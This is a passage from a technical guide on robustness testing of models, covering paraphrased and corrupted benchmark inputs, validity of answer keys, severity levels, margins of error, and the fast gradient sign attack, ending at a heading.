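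These results are from 2021, for models that developers had mostly trained for a single task. The tests don't support Gui and colleagues' claim that most of the models were "almost unusable in real scenarios". Predicting accuracy in use would require knowing how often real reviews praise one dish and criticise another, and the transformed datasets don't show this because a program put such sentences there.

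### Checking that the answer key still holds

If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the rewritten texts, a model that understands every text scores 95%, and the tester would report a five-point drop that isn't the model's fault. This is the main risk in testing with rewritten text, and it's easy to miss because the model's answers to the faulty items look like ordinary errors.

TextFlint computes five measures of quality. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, GPT-2, predicts the text, and it is low for fluent writing. Edit distance is the number of small edits needed to turn the original text into the new one. The replacement ratio is the share of words that differ, and BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words. For semantic similarity, a program turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Testers can use these measures to reject gibberish, but none directly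 tests whether the correct answer has changed.

An example from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, shows how a paraphrase can change the answer without anyone noticing. The task is to decide whether two questions are equivalent:

- Original pair: "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The correct answer is "not equivalent", because the ages differ.
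- Rewritten first question: "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about someone aged 24, so the correct answer is "equivalent".
- The key still has "not equivalent". A model that answers "equivalent" is right, and the test records an error.

The new question is short, readable and on the same subject, so it would probably pass measures of fluency and similarity. A program that compared the numbers in the two versions would catch it, and testers can run similar checks for names and negations. Wang and colleagues print this pair among the examples from their benchmark, so it apparently passed their human checks too.

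Gui and colleagues also had people rate a sample of 100 pairs of original and rewritten texts for each transformation and task, or about 50,000 texts in total. Three native speakers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored the texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality. On the restaurant reviews, simulated scanning errors lowered grammaticality from 4.15 to 3.12, but plausibility only from 4.12 to 4.03. Joining texts for the name-finding task lowered plausibility from 4.14 to 3.54, because the sentences no longer belonged together.

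Such ratings measure whether people can read the text and find it natural, but not whether the original answer is still correct. When the program replaced words in the restaurant reviews with their antonyms, the plausibility rating fell from 4.09 to 4.03, even though antonyms can turn praise into complaint.

Wang and colleagues built a harder benchmark, AdvGLUE, by applying 14 methods for producing adversarial text to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Some of these methods are automatic and search for rewrites that make a model fail. To check the labels of the texts these automatic methods produced, five annotators labelled each text that had passed a first round of filters. A text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them agreed and the majority chose the original label.

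They say in their summary that around 90% of the automatically generated examples change the meaning or mislead people. Their breakdown doesn't support so high a figure, because most of the rejected texts never reached an annotator. The average figures for attacks on individual words in film reviews are as follows.

| Outcome | Share of texts that had fooled a model |
|---|---|
| Rejected automatically: did not fool two other models as well | 61.5% |
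| Rejected automatically: departed too far from the original | 16.0% |
| Rejected by annotators: too little agreement | 8.1% |
| Rejected by annotators: majority chose a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

The annotators therefore saw about 22% of the texts and rejected 53% of those. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the texts they saw. These rates are still very high, though partly because the tasks are difficult. On unaltered examples, the same qualified annotators were individually right only 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task.

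Whether a rewritten text is still valid depends heavily on the kind of rewrite. On the film reviews, annotators rejected about 22% of the texts that TextBugger had altered with typos, and about 63% of those in which TextFooler had replaced words with supposed synonyms. Typos make a text look worse, but a reader can usually recover a misspelt word, and cannot recover the original from a near-synonym with a different meaning.

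*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 378 adults judged whether texts expressed a positive or negative opinion. They gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and to 71.86% of the texts that nine automatic attacks had produced. Four of the nine attacks made no statistically significant difference.

Neither set of figures applies directly to TextFlint's transformations. An attack keeps the rewrites that change a model's answer, and a rewrite can easily do that by changing the text's meaning. A fixed program does not select rewrites this way, so it probably produces a smaller share of invalid texts. The tester still has to measure that share, ideally by asking people to do the original task on a sample of the rewritten texts.

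### Paraphrased questions for large language models

More recent studies test large language models, which answer questions on many subjects without separate training for each task. Testers usually have another language model reword the questions in an existing benchmark.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on paraphrased benchmark questions. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and left the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, one did better and five showed little change. Average accuracy over all models was about 59% on the originals and 54% on the paraphrases, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions.

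Part of the five-point gap could come from faulty paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues argue that their paraphrases are sound because models give more distinct answers to a question as the number of wordings grows. But adding a wording, even a faulty one, can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so this growth is not evidence that the paraphrases are valid. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further checks.

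Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked their paraphrases more thoroughly. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared too many words with the original. Two more filters tested the meaning, one using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether both versions asked for exactly the same information and the other using an inference model to test whether each version followed from the other. People then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions were the same in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

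The study tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions, and the models had to write their own answers. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points. Because 2% to 8% of the paraphrases were in doubt, errors in them could explain part of an average drop of that size.

Individual answers changed far more than average accuracy did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose slightly, from 80.6% with the original wording to 82.1% with the most frequent answer across all wordings. The two answers differed on 12.7% of the problems, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

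*The Wording Effect* (2026) also counts changes in both directions. In one example, Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, had to solve a problem whose answer is 188 mm. When the tester reorganised the sentences without changing the content, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions get a different "correctness label" after rewording. On the factual questions, the labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so changes between a wrong answer and no answer also count. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the rate is 21.8%. But the model was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% can have switched between right and not right. At least 5.9% must therefore have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

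Two other scores show how much depends on wording. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers wording j of question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of questions. Then

$$A_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\max_j c_{ij},\qquad A_{\text{strict}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\min_j c_{ij}.$$

$A_{\text{any}}$ is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording, and $A_{\text{strict}}$ is the share that it gets right in every wording. Suppose a model answers two questions, each in four wordings. It gets one question right in all four wordings and the other in only two. Its average accuracy is 75%, its $A_{\text{any}}$ is 100% and its $A_{\text{strict}}$ is 50%.

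$A_{\text{strict}}$ is a worst case over a fixed list of wordings, like the rotation search by Engstrom and colleagues. It cannot rise as the list grows, so two values are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. It is also more sensitive than an average to invalid paraphrases, because a single invalid one is enough to fail a question.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

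$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, after averaging over wordings, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance between wordings of the same question. In the example with two questions, 0.0625 of the variance comes from the questions and 0.125 from the wordings. The total is 0.1875, so wording accounts for two thirds of it. In their experiments, wording accounted for up to half of the variation for a given model. They ran each test once, so this share also includes any randomness in the models' answers.

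### Which rewrites do the most damage

Romanou and colleagues compared paraphrases with cruder, word-level changes. GPT-4o wrote three kinds of paraphrase, one with different vocabulary, one with different syntax and one without restrictions. The word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, and words that a program had split or run together. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

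| Model | Paraphrases | Word-level changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 9.4 |

For every model except GPT-5, paraphrases lowered the score by less than one point, while word-level changes lowered it by at least six. The comparison is slightly unfair to the word-level changes, because there are more of them and the worst of a larger group tends to give a larger drop. Invalid texts probably don't explain the difference. A language model judged 100 examples of each change on each benchmark, and experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest changes. Of the judged texts, 99.8% kept all the information that the question needed. GPT-5 might do better with more reasoning.

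Romanou and colleagues suggest two explanations for the small effect of paraphrases. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier than the originals, because language models tend to write in a standard style that other language models may handle well. If the second explanation is right, such tests underestimate how much real users' wording harms performance. Paraphrases written by people would show which explanation is right, but they are expensive to collect for thousands of questions.

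In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a Llama model to rewrite test questions, either by replacing words with synonyms or by rearranging sentences according to grammatical rules, for example from active to passive. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 points, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.64. The researchers conclude that language models depend more on surface vocabulary than on abstract knowledge of language.

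Their own example suggests another explanation, which is that the rewriting damaged some of the questions. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing". The Llama model made these changes despite instructions to keep specialist terms. A student who knew the theory by name might also hesitate, so some of the 7.72 points probably come from damage to the questions.

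A second benchmark in the same study supports this. On SQuAD, where the model copies its answer from a passage, Kostić and colleagues protected the words of the answer. Averaging their results for each model gives a drop in exactly correct answers of about 4.2 points for synonyms and 2.7 for rearrangement. The gap between the two is 1.5 points, compared with 6 on MMLU. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

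Changing the answer options can also raise scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a scoring method that gives each option the score of its highest-scoring paraphrase. When only the correct option had paraphrases, scores rose by 5 to 9 points, because the right answer had more chances to score well than the wrong ones. A tester who rewrites options therefore has to treat them all alike.

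As with relative mCE, a weak model can look stable because it has little accuracy to lose. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested nine small models on paraphrased MMLU questions. Several scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and paraphrasing barely changed their scores. The strongest, Gemma3-12B, fell from 56.67% to 55.51% or 54.34%, depending on the paraphrasing method. Lunardi and colleagues similarly found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers, while among larger models accuracy and consistency rose together.

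Scores can also drop for a reason unrelated to language skills. If a model saw the original question and its answer during training, rewording removes an unfair advantage. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this because more models did better with the original wording on older benchmarks. The correlation was weak (−0.33), based on six benchmarks and not statistically significant, so the explanation is possible but unproven.

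### Changes in ranking

Someone choosing between models may care more about how the models rank than about how far their scores drop. Studies seem to disagree on whether rewriting the text changes the ranking. Lunardi and colleagues found that the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a Kendall's tau above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order. Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues also found unstable rankings on complex tasks.

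Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies count changes in ranking. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 pairs to switch order. But a count of altered rankings registers a change even if only two nearly equal models swap places. The models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart for a shift of a few points to reverse their order. Paraphrasing is therefore unlikely to reverse a comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but it can easily reverse one between two models a point apart.

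Whoever picks the paraphrases can also influence the result. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) found that rewrites chosen to hurt one model could change its rank while leaving its competitors largely unaffected. They used only 285 questions and small open models, but their finding is a good reason to fix the set of rewrites before looking at any model's answers.

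## Choosing severity levels and reading the results

A tester who designs a test in advance also has to choose how strong each change will be. Most benchmarks use a few severity levels, each a setting in the program that makes the change. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which follows the ImageNet-C design, the five levels of impulse noise turn 3, 6, 9, 17 and 27% of the pixels black or white. The levels are in order of strength but not evenly spaced. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds 3 percentage points of damaged pixels, and going from level 4 to level 5 adds 10.

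### What fixed levels make possible

Fog density can take any value, so nobody can test all of them. Using five severity levels for each of 15 corruptions gives 75 combinations, or cells, and a tester can run every model on all of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set partly to stop researchers from changing the test or picking the results that suited them. With a fixed grid, nobody can choose a fog density that favors their model after seeing the scores.

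*AegisBench* (2026) describes a test for programs that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs. The test derives all its random elements from the image's identifier, the corruption, the severity level and a shared random seed, so every tester can generate exactly the same images. Lengths such as blur width scale with the longer side of the image, so a given level stays constant relative to image size.

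Scores at separate levels also show things that an average hides. Here are the accuracies of two invented models under one corruption.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 75% | 45% | 30% | 65% |
| B | 78% | 72% | 66% | 58% | 51% | 65% |

Suppose a buyer requires at least 70% accuracy at every level up to 3. Model A meets this requirement, but model B falls below 70% at level 3. A buyer whose product must work under the heaviest corruption should prefer B, which is 13 points more accurate at level 4 and 21 points more accurate at level 5. The curve also shows that A's accuracy drops sharply, by 30 points, between levels 3 and 4.

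The choice of levels can therefore decide which model scores higher. Without level 5, A averages 73.8% and B 68.5%, while a test at level 5 alone puts B far ahead. Researchers do both. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing the internal representations of vision models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which concerns models that adapt during the test, uses only level 5, as earlier work on the subject did. Using one level cuts ImageNet-C from 3.75 million images to 750,000, but the results can't show whether a method helps or hurts in light fog.

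Low levels can also be uninformative, because they hardly separate models that are all strong. When Zaigrajew's team tested CLIP, a model from OpenAI that matches images with text, Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy only from level 3, and shot noise only from level 4. The mildest levels are still useful for checking a requirement, because a buyer wants to know that nothing goes wrong in light noise.

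A requirement stated in severity levels also has to correspond to the conditions in which the model will work. *AegisBench* orders its levels from mild to severe, but it does not fit them to measurements from real incidents or claim that any level matches a particular event. A buyer who needs 70% accuracy when visibility is 100 metres would have to photograph real fog at that visibility and find the level that most closely matches the photographs.

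### How precise each cell is

The accuracy in a cell is an estimate from a sample of inputs. If the model gets a share p of n inputs right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy and 1,000 inputs, the 95% margin of error for a single cell is 2.5 percentage points either way. If a tester calculates this margin for all 75 cells, about four of the intervals can be expected to miss the true accuracy by chance. To be 95% confident that all 75 intervals contain the true accuracies, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error rate by 75, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. This raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.40 and widens the margin to 4.3 points.

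The wider margin can change a verdict. If the two invented models were tested on 1,000 inputs per cell, A's 75% at level 3 would have a lower limit of 72.3% on its own and 70.3% with the correction, so A passes either way. B's 66% would have an upper limit of 68.9% on its own, so B fails without the correction. With the correction, the upper limit rises to 71.1%, and a tester who wants all 75 verdicts to be right together can't rule out that B's true accuracy at level 3 is above 70%.

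Sampling error is small on the full ImageNet-C, where each cell has 50,000 images and the margin of error at 80% accuracy is under 0.4 points. LAION-C, from Li and colleagues, has 4,368 images per cell and a margin of about 1.2 points. The margin is larger for testers who use a small subset to save time, and halving it takes four times as many inputs.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. Five paraphrases of each of 200 questions make 1,000 texts, but a model that can't answer a question will probably fail on all five versions, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives. The cells of a grid usually use the same photographs too, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. The Bonferroni correction is still valid in that case, but its margins are wider than necessary. Testing two models on the same photographs makes them easier to compare, because the tester can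 look only at the photographs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. None of these margins accounts for the choice of corruptions, so a precise score on simulated fog may still be a poor guide to performance in real fog.

### Equal levels, unequal difficulty

Fog and blur at level 3 are not necessarily equally hard. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mCE adjusts for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors, but only for each corruption as a whole, not at individual levels.

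Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how strong such levels are. For each corruption and level, they averaged a measure of the difference between clean and altered images:

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}d\big(x^{(n)},\tilde{x}^{(n)}\big),$$

where $x^{(n)}$ is a clean image, $\tilde{x}^{(n)}$ is its altered copy and N is the number of images. They used three measures: PSNR compares pixel values, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares features that a neural network computes. On these measures, the levels of ImageNet-C's corruptions are unevenly spaced, and some corruptions do not get steadily stronger from one level to the next.

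Corruptions with the same name can also have different severity scales. Becker's team compared two programs called "Gaussian blur", one from the ImageNet-C code and one from research on image quality. Both have five levels, but the levels don't match. A paper that reports accuracy "under Gaussian blur at level 3" also needs to name the program it used.

Becker and colleagues present their measures as descriptions of strength and do not claim that they predict difficulty. Results in *AegisBench* support this caution. Each of its corruptions has three levels and a measurable image statistic, such as contrast, that should either rise or fall steadily with each level. Eight of the nine corruptions pass this check, and the developers inspected the ninth by eye. Although smoke haze and dust haze have nearly the same contrast at every level (0.0475 and 0.0489 at level 3), one detection program found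 39.1% of the people under one and only 5.8% under the other.

The same setting can also affect two photographs differently. For example, brightening makes objects harder to see in a photograph that is already bright and easier to see in a dark one (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*). The accuracy at a brightness level is therefore an average over photographs that brightening made worse, hardly changed or improved.

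At the highest severity level, the object may no longer be visible. Zaigrajew and colleagues drop level 5 for this reason, though they support the decision with sample images rather than a count. *SnapBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search for information about something a user has photographed, does include a count. People looked at 750 images at the highest of its three levels, about 50 for each of 15 changes, and marked whether they could identify the target. They could identify it in only 10% of the images altered by mosaics, watermarks, low light, downscaling or cropping. *SnapBench* attributes 89% of the loss in retrieval accuracy under these five changes to images in which people could not identify the target.

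They also suggest that the shape of the curve shows what went wrong. A steady decline would mean the model is weak, and a sudden drop at the last level would mean the image has lost its information. The shape is useful for deciding which images to inspect, but it isn't reliable enough to establish the cause of the errors. Model A in the invented example loses 30 points between levels 3 and 4, while B loses only 8 on the same images, so most of A's new errors can't be due to missing information. A sudden drop can also come from a large step between settings, such as the jump from 9% to 17% of pixels in impulse noise. Asking people to look at a sample, as was done for *SnapBench*, gives better evidence.

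### Sampling the whole visual range

Shen and colleagues replace the fixed levels with a continuous scale of visible damage. They start from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula based on statistical models of natural images and human vision. It estimates how much information a person can extract from the altered image, as a share of what they can extract from the original. The visual change between an image x and its altered copy x′ is

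$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big).$$

A visual change of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. VIF can exceed 1 when a change improves the image, and the formula then sets the visual change to 0. In one example, a barely visible layer of frost gives 0.005, and two heavier layers give 0.71 and 0.96.

The test has five steps.

1. The program picks a random photograph and a random setting of the corruption, and repeats this 50,000 times.
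2. It calculates the visual change for each altered copy and sorts the copies into 40 bins.
3. For each bin with enough images, it calculates the share that the classifier gets right.
4. It fits a smooth curve to these shares. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and can never rise.
5. It calculates the area under the curve, which is the score:

$$\hat{R}_a=\int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv,$$

where $s_a(v)$ is the fitted accuracy at visual change v. Suppose a classifier's accuracy stays at 90% until the visual change reaches 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 10% at 1. The first half of the range contributes 0.45 to the area and the second half 0.25, so the score is 0.70. This is the accuracy that the classifier would have if every degree of visual change were equally common.

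The same bins show how much of the range ImageNet-C covers. Shen's team counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. (The percentages they report are all multiples of 1/39, so one of the 40 bins apparently played no part.)

| Corruption | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
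| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C covers less of the range for every corruption, even though it has five times as many images for each. None of its defocus blur images have a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8, and almost none of its Gaussian noise images have one below 0.5.

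The gap can change which of two models ranks higher. SIN and SIN_IN_IN are versions of ResNet-50 trained to rely more on shape and less on texture. Under Gaussian noise, SIN has the higher accuracy on ImageNet-C, but SIN_IN_IN has the larger area under the curve. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of mild noise in ImageNet-C, which would mean that SIN_IN_IN does better under mild noise and SIN under heavy noise.

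Shen's team describes the ImageNet-C result as biased, which is fair if the aim is to cover the whole range of severity evenly. But the area score also depends on a choice of weights. It gives a faint change the same weight as one that destroys nearly the whole picture, and few cameras produce the two equally often. The team accepts that other weights may suit other uses, such as extra weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic. The swap in the two models' ranking is good evidence that five settings can miss a difference between models, but which model is more robust depends on how much noise the user expects.

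The same study compared 21 models with people. Its 7,718 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point that depended on the corruption. Under Gaussian noise, no model matched people over the whole range, but the best three were more accurate than people when the visual change was above 0.85. An image that people can't identify at a glance may therefore still contain enough information for a model. Before dropping a severity level because the object is hidden, a tester should let people look at the images for longer than 200 milliseconds.

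People's accuracy curves for four types of noise were too similar to tell apart statistically, but many models did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise once the visual change passed 0.8. So even a scale that closely follows human vision doesn't make two corruptions equally hard for a model.

The method also has practical limits. VIF works for changes to pixel values but can't measure the severity of a rotation. Random settings seldom produce mild shot noise or impulse noise, so the fitted curve covers part of the range with little or no data. At 80% accuracy, a bin of 20 images has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a single bin is a poor basis for a pass-or-fail decision.

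A tester could combine the two approaches by setting the fixed levels according to visual change. For each photograph, the program would search for the settings that produce visual change values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. This keeps the grid finite and spaces the levels evenly, but requires a separate search for every photograph.

### Severity levels compared with ε

In a gradient-based test, the budget ε takes the place of the severity level, but it behaves differently because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does. For example, a change that moves no pixel value by more than 4/255 also moves none by more than 8/255. A classifier that is right for every change within the larger budget must also be right for every change within the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured value rises, the attack at the larger budget missed damaging changes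 that the attack at the smaller budget found.

Severity levels are not nested in this way, because the test at level 4 uses one altered copy of each photograph and does not include the copy from level 3. A classifier may fail on a dark photograph at brightness level 1 and succeed at level 2, because the extra light makes the object easier to see. If going up a level corrects 50 answers out of 1,000 and makes 30 correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points even though the test is working properly.

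If true robust accuracy is above 70% at 8/255, it is above 70% at every smaller budget, but accuracy above 70% at severity level 3 doesn't guarantee the same at levels 1 and 2, so a tester has to check all three. The curve from Shen and colleagues can never rise, so it would hide a real improvement at a higher severity level.

Severity levels can't in general be converted into values of ε. Impulse noise that turns a mid-grey pixel value of 0.5 black or white changes it by 0.5, about 16 times the common budget of 8/255. Even the mildest impulse noise is therefore far outside the usual L∞ ball, but level 1 affects only 3% of the pixels, and the object is normally still easy to recognise. A gradient-based attack inside the ball can do much more harm with a change that is harder to see.

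### Severity scales for text

Some methods of altering text have a strength setting, such as the probability of an error in TextFlint's simulated scanning mistakes. Others, such as back-translation, may have no such setting. The tester can instead grade each new sentence by measuring how far it is from the original, as Shen's team graded photographs after altering them.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, built a toolkit called RobTest that grades rewrites with three measures similar to TextFlint's:

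$$D_w=\frac{n_w}{N_w},\qquad D_c=\frac{n_c}{N_c},\qquad D_s=1-\cos(e,e').$$

$D_w$ is the share of words changed, $n_w/N_w$. $D_c$ is the character-level edit distance $n_c$ divided by the text's length in characters, $N_c$. $D_s$ compares the vectors e and e′ that represent the meanings of the two sentences, and is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction.

A short review shows how the first two measures can mislead. The original is "I would come back".

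| Rewritten text | Share of words changed | Relative edit distance | Same opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would not come back" | 25% | 24% | No |
| "I woud cmoe bakc" | 75% | 29% | Yes |

The change that is smaller on both scales reverses the meaning. The percentage of words changed also depends on the length of the text. Changing one word alters 25% of a four-word review but 5% of a twenty-word one, and it is impossible to change only 5% of the words in a ten-word text.

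Semantic similarity is closer to what the tester cares about, but its values depend on the model used to compute them, so 0.1 from one model may not equal 0.1 from another. Filtering by similarity can also remove texts that belong in the test. Chen's team cite a film review with the misspellings "chancs" and "takke". A filter based on similarity or fluency might discard it as unnatural, although real users write this way and the meaning is clear.

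People can judge directly whether a rewrite is still valid. For each kind of rewrite and each degree of change, Chen and colleagues showed three annotators 50 texts that had fooled a model. The annotators voted on whether each text kept its original label and meaning. The table gives the share of texts judged valid for six of the eleven kinds of rewrite.

| Kind of rewrite | Measure | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
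|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, one per changed word | Words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Typos, without that limit | Characters | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Different word endings | Words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Synonyms | Words | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Different sentence structure | Meaning | not given | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Irrelevant text at the end | Meaning | 98% | 94% | 94% | 82% | 64% |

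At a nominal degree of 0.3, the share of valid texts ranges from 6% to 100%. For typos alone it is 100% or 26%, depending on whether the measure counts words or characters. A degree of 0.3 is therefore not comparable across kinds of rewrite, just as level 3 is not comparable between fog and blur. With 50 texts per figure, the margins of error reach 14 points, far too small to explain these differences. As with AdvGLUE, the shares would probably be higher for rewrites not selected for fooling a model.

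Human grades are the best check on whether a test is fair, but they don't provide a natural unit of severity either. They depend on which question the annotators answer, as the plausibility ratings for TextFlint's antonyms showed. They also measure whether a text is valid rather than how strongly it was changed. Almost all the texts with different word endings are valid at every degree of change, so their grades don't separate light changes from heavy ones.

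For back-translation, a tester can produce several versions of each text, group them by $D_s$, and ask people to check a sample from each group. The tester then keeps only the groups in which nearly all the answers are still correct. The figures for sentence structure suggest that the usable range of $D_s$ may be narrow.

A tester can alter a text in many ways at the same degree, so they also have to choose between an average and a worst-case score. Chen's team generated at least 100 versions of each of 1,000 texts at every degree. With typos at a degree of 0.05, RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, did well on average but often failed on at least one version of a text. At high degrees, most of the attacks pushed the worst-case score close to zero, which made it hard to compare models. Lower degrees are therefore more informative for worst-case scores, and they also produce fewer invalid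 texts.

Chen and colleagues combine the degrees into one score that gives the most weight to the mildest changes. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ be the scores from the highest degree to the lowest. Then

$$V_1=\theta_1,\qquad V_t=\beta V_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\theta_t,$$

and $V_n$ is the final score. With five degrees and β = 0.5, the lowest degree has half the weight, the next has a quarter, the middle one has an eighth and the two highest have a sixteenth each. Applied to the two invented models from the start of this section, the formula turns the tie at 65% into a lead for A, with 80.3% against 72.1%.

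In the formula, a smaller β gives heavily altered texts less weight, but the paper recommends it for high-stakes uses on the grounds that it gives them more. With β = 0.9, the highest degree has 66% of the weight and B leads by 57.3% to 45.7%, whereas a small β puts almost all the weight on the lowest degree. Publishing the score at every degree reduces the harm from a poor choice of β, because readers can then apply their own weights.

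## Testing with norm-bounded gradient attacks

To run a gradient-based test, the tester fixes a norm and a budget ε, attacks every input that the classifier classifies correctly, and counts the inputs that the classifier still gets right afterwards. The main difficulty is making the attack strong enough, because a weak attack makes any model look robust.

### The one-step attack

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at an image x with correct label y. A small change δ alters the loss by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry:

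$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i.$$

Under an L∞ budget, each $\delta_i$ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every $\delta_i$ is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It needs one gradient per image. After perturbing the image, the program clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

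The best change depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget it is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which changes the pixels with large gradients most and the others very little.

### Why small chosen changes work

A linear classifier shows where the damage comes from. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then sums the results and a constant to get a score. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. The attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

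FGSM moves every value by 0.031 in the direction that lowers the score of a cat photograph. Each value contributes 0.01 × 0.031, and all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so the score falls by

$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96.$$

If the tester picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the total is the standard deviation of the sum, which grows with the square root of the number of values:

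$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017.$$

The FGSM change is about 55 times as effective as a random one, although both move every value by the same amount. For a cat photograph with a score of 0.5, FGSM lowers the score to −0.46 and the answer becomes "dog". For a random change to flip the answer, its effect would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from the average, which won't happen in any practical number of trials.

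The ratio of 55 is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives a ratio of 388. Both ratios are upper limits because they assume weights of equal size. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, those few determine the outcome under either kind of change, and the ratio is smaller.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst change exactly because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for tiny effects to add up and fool them in the same way. Their argument explains why one step often succeeds, but a network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one step can also fail.

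### Repeating the step

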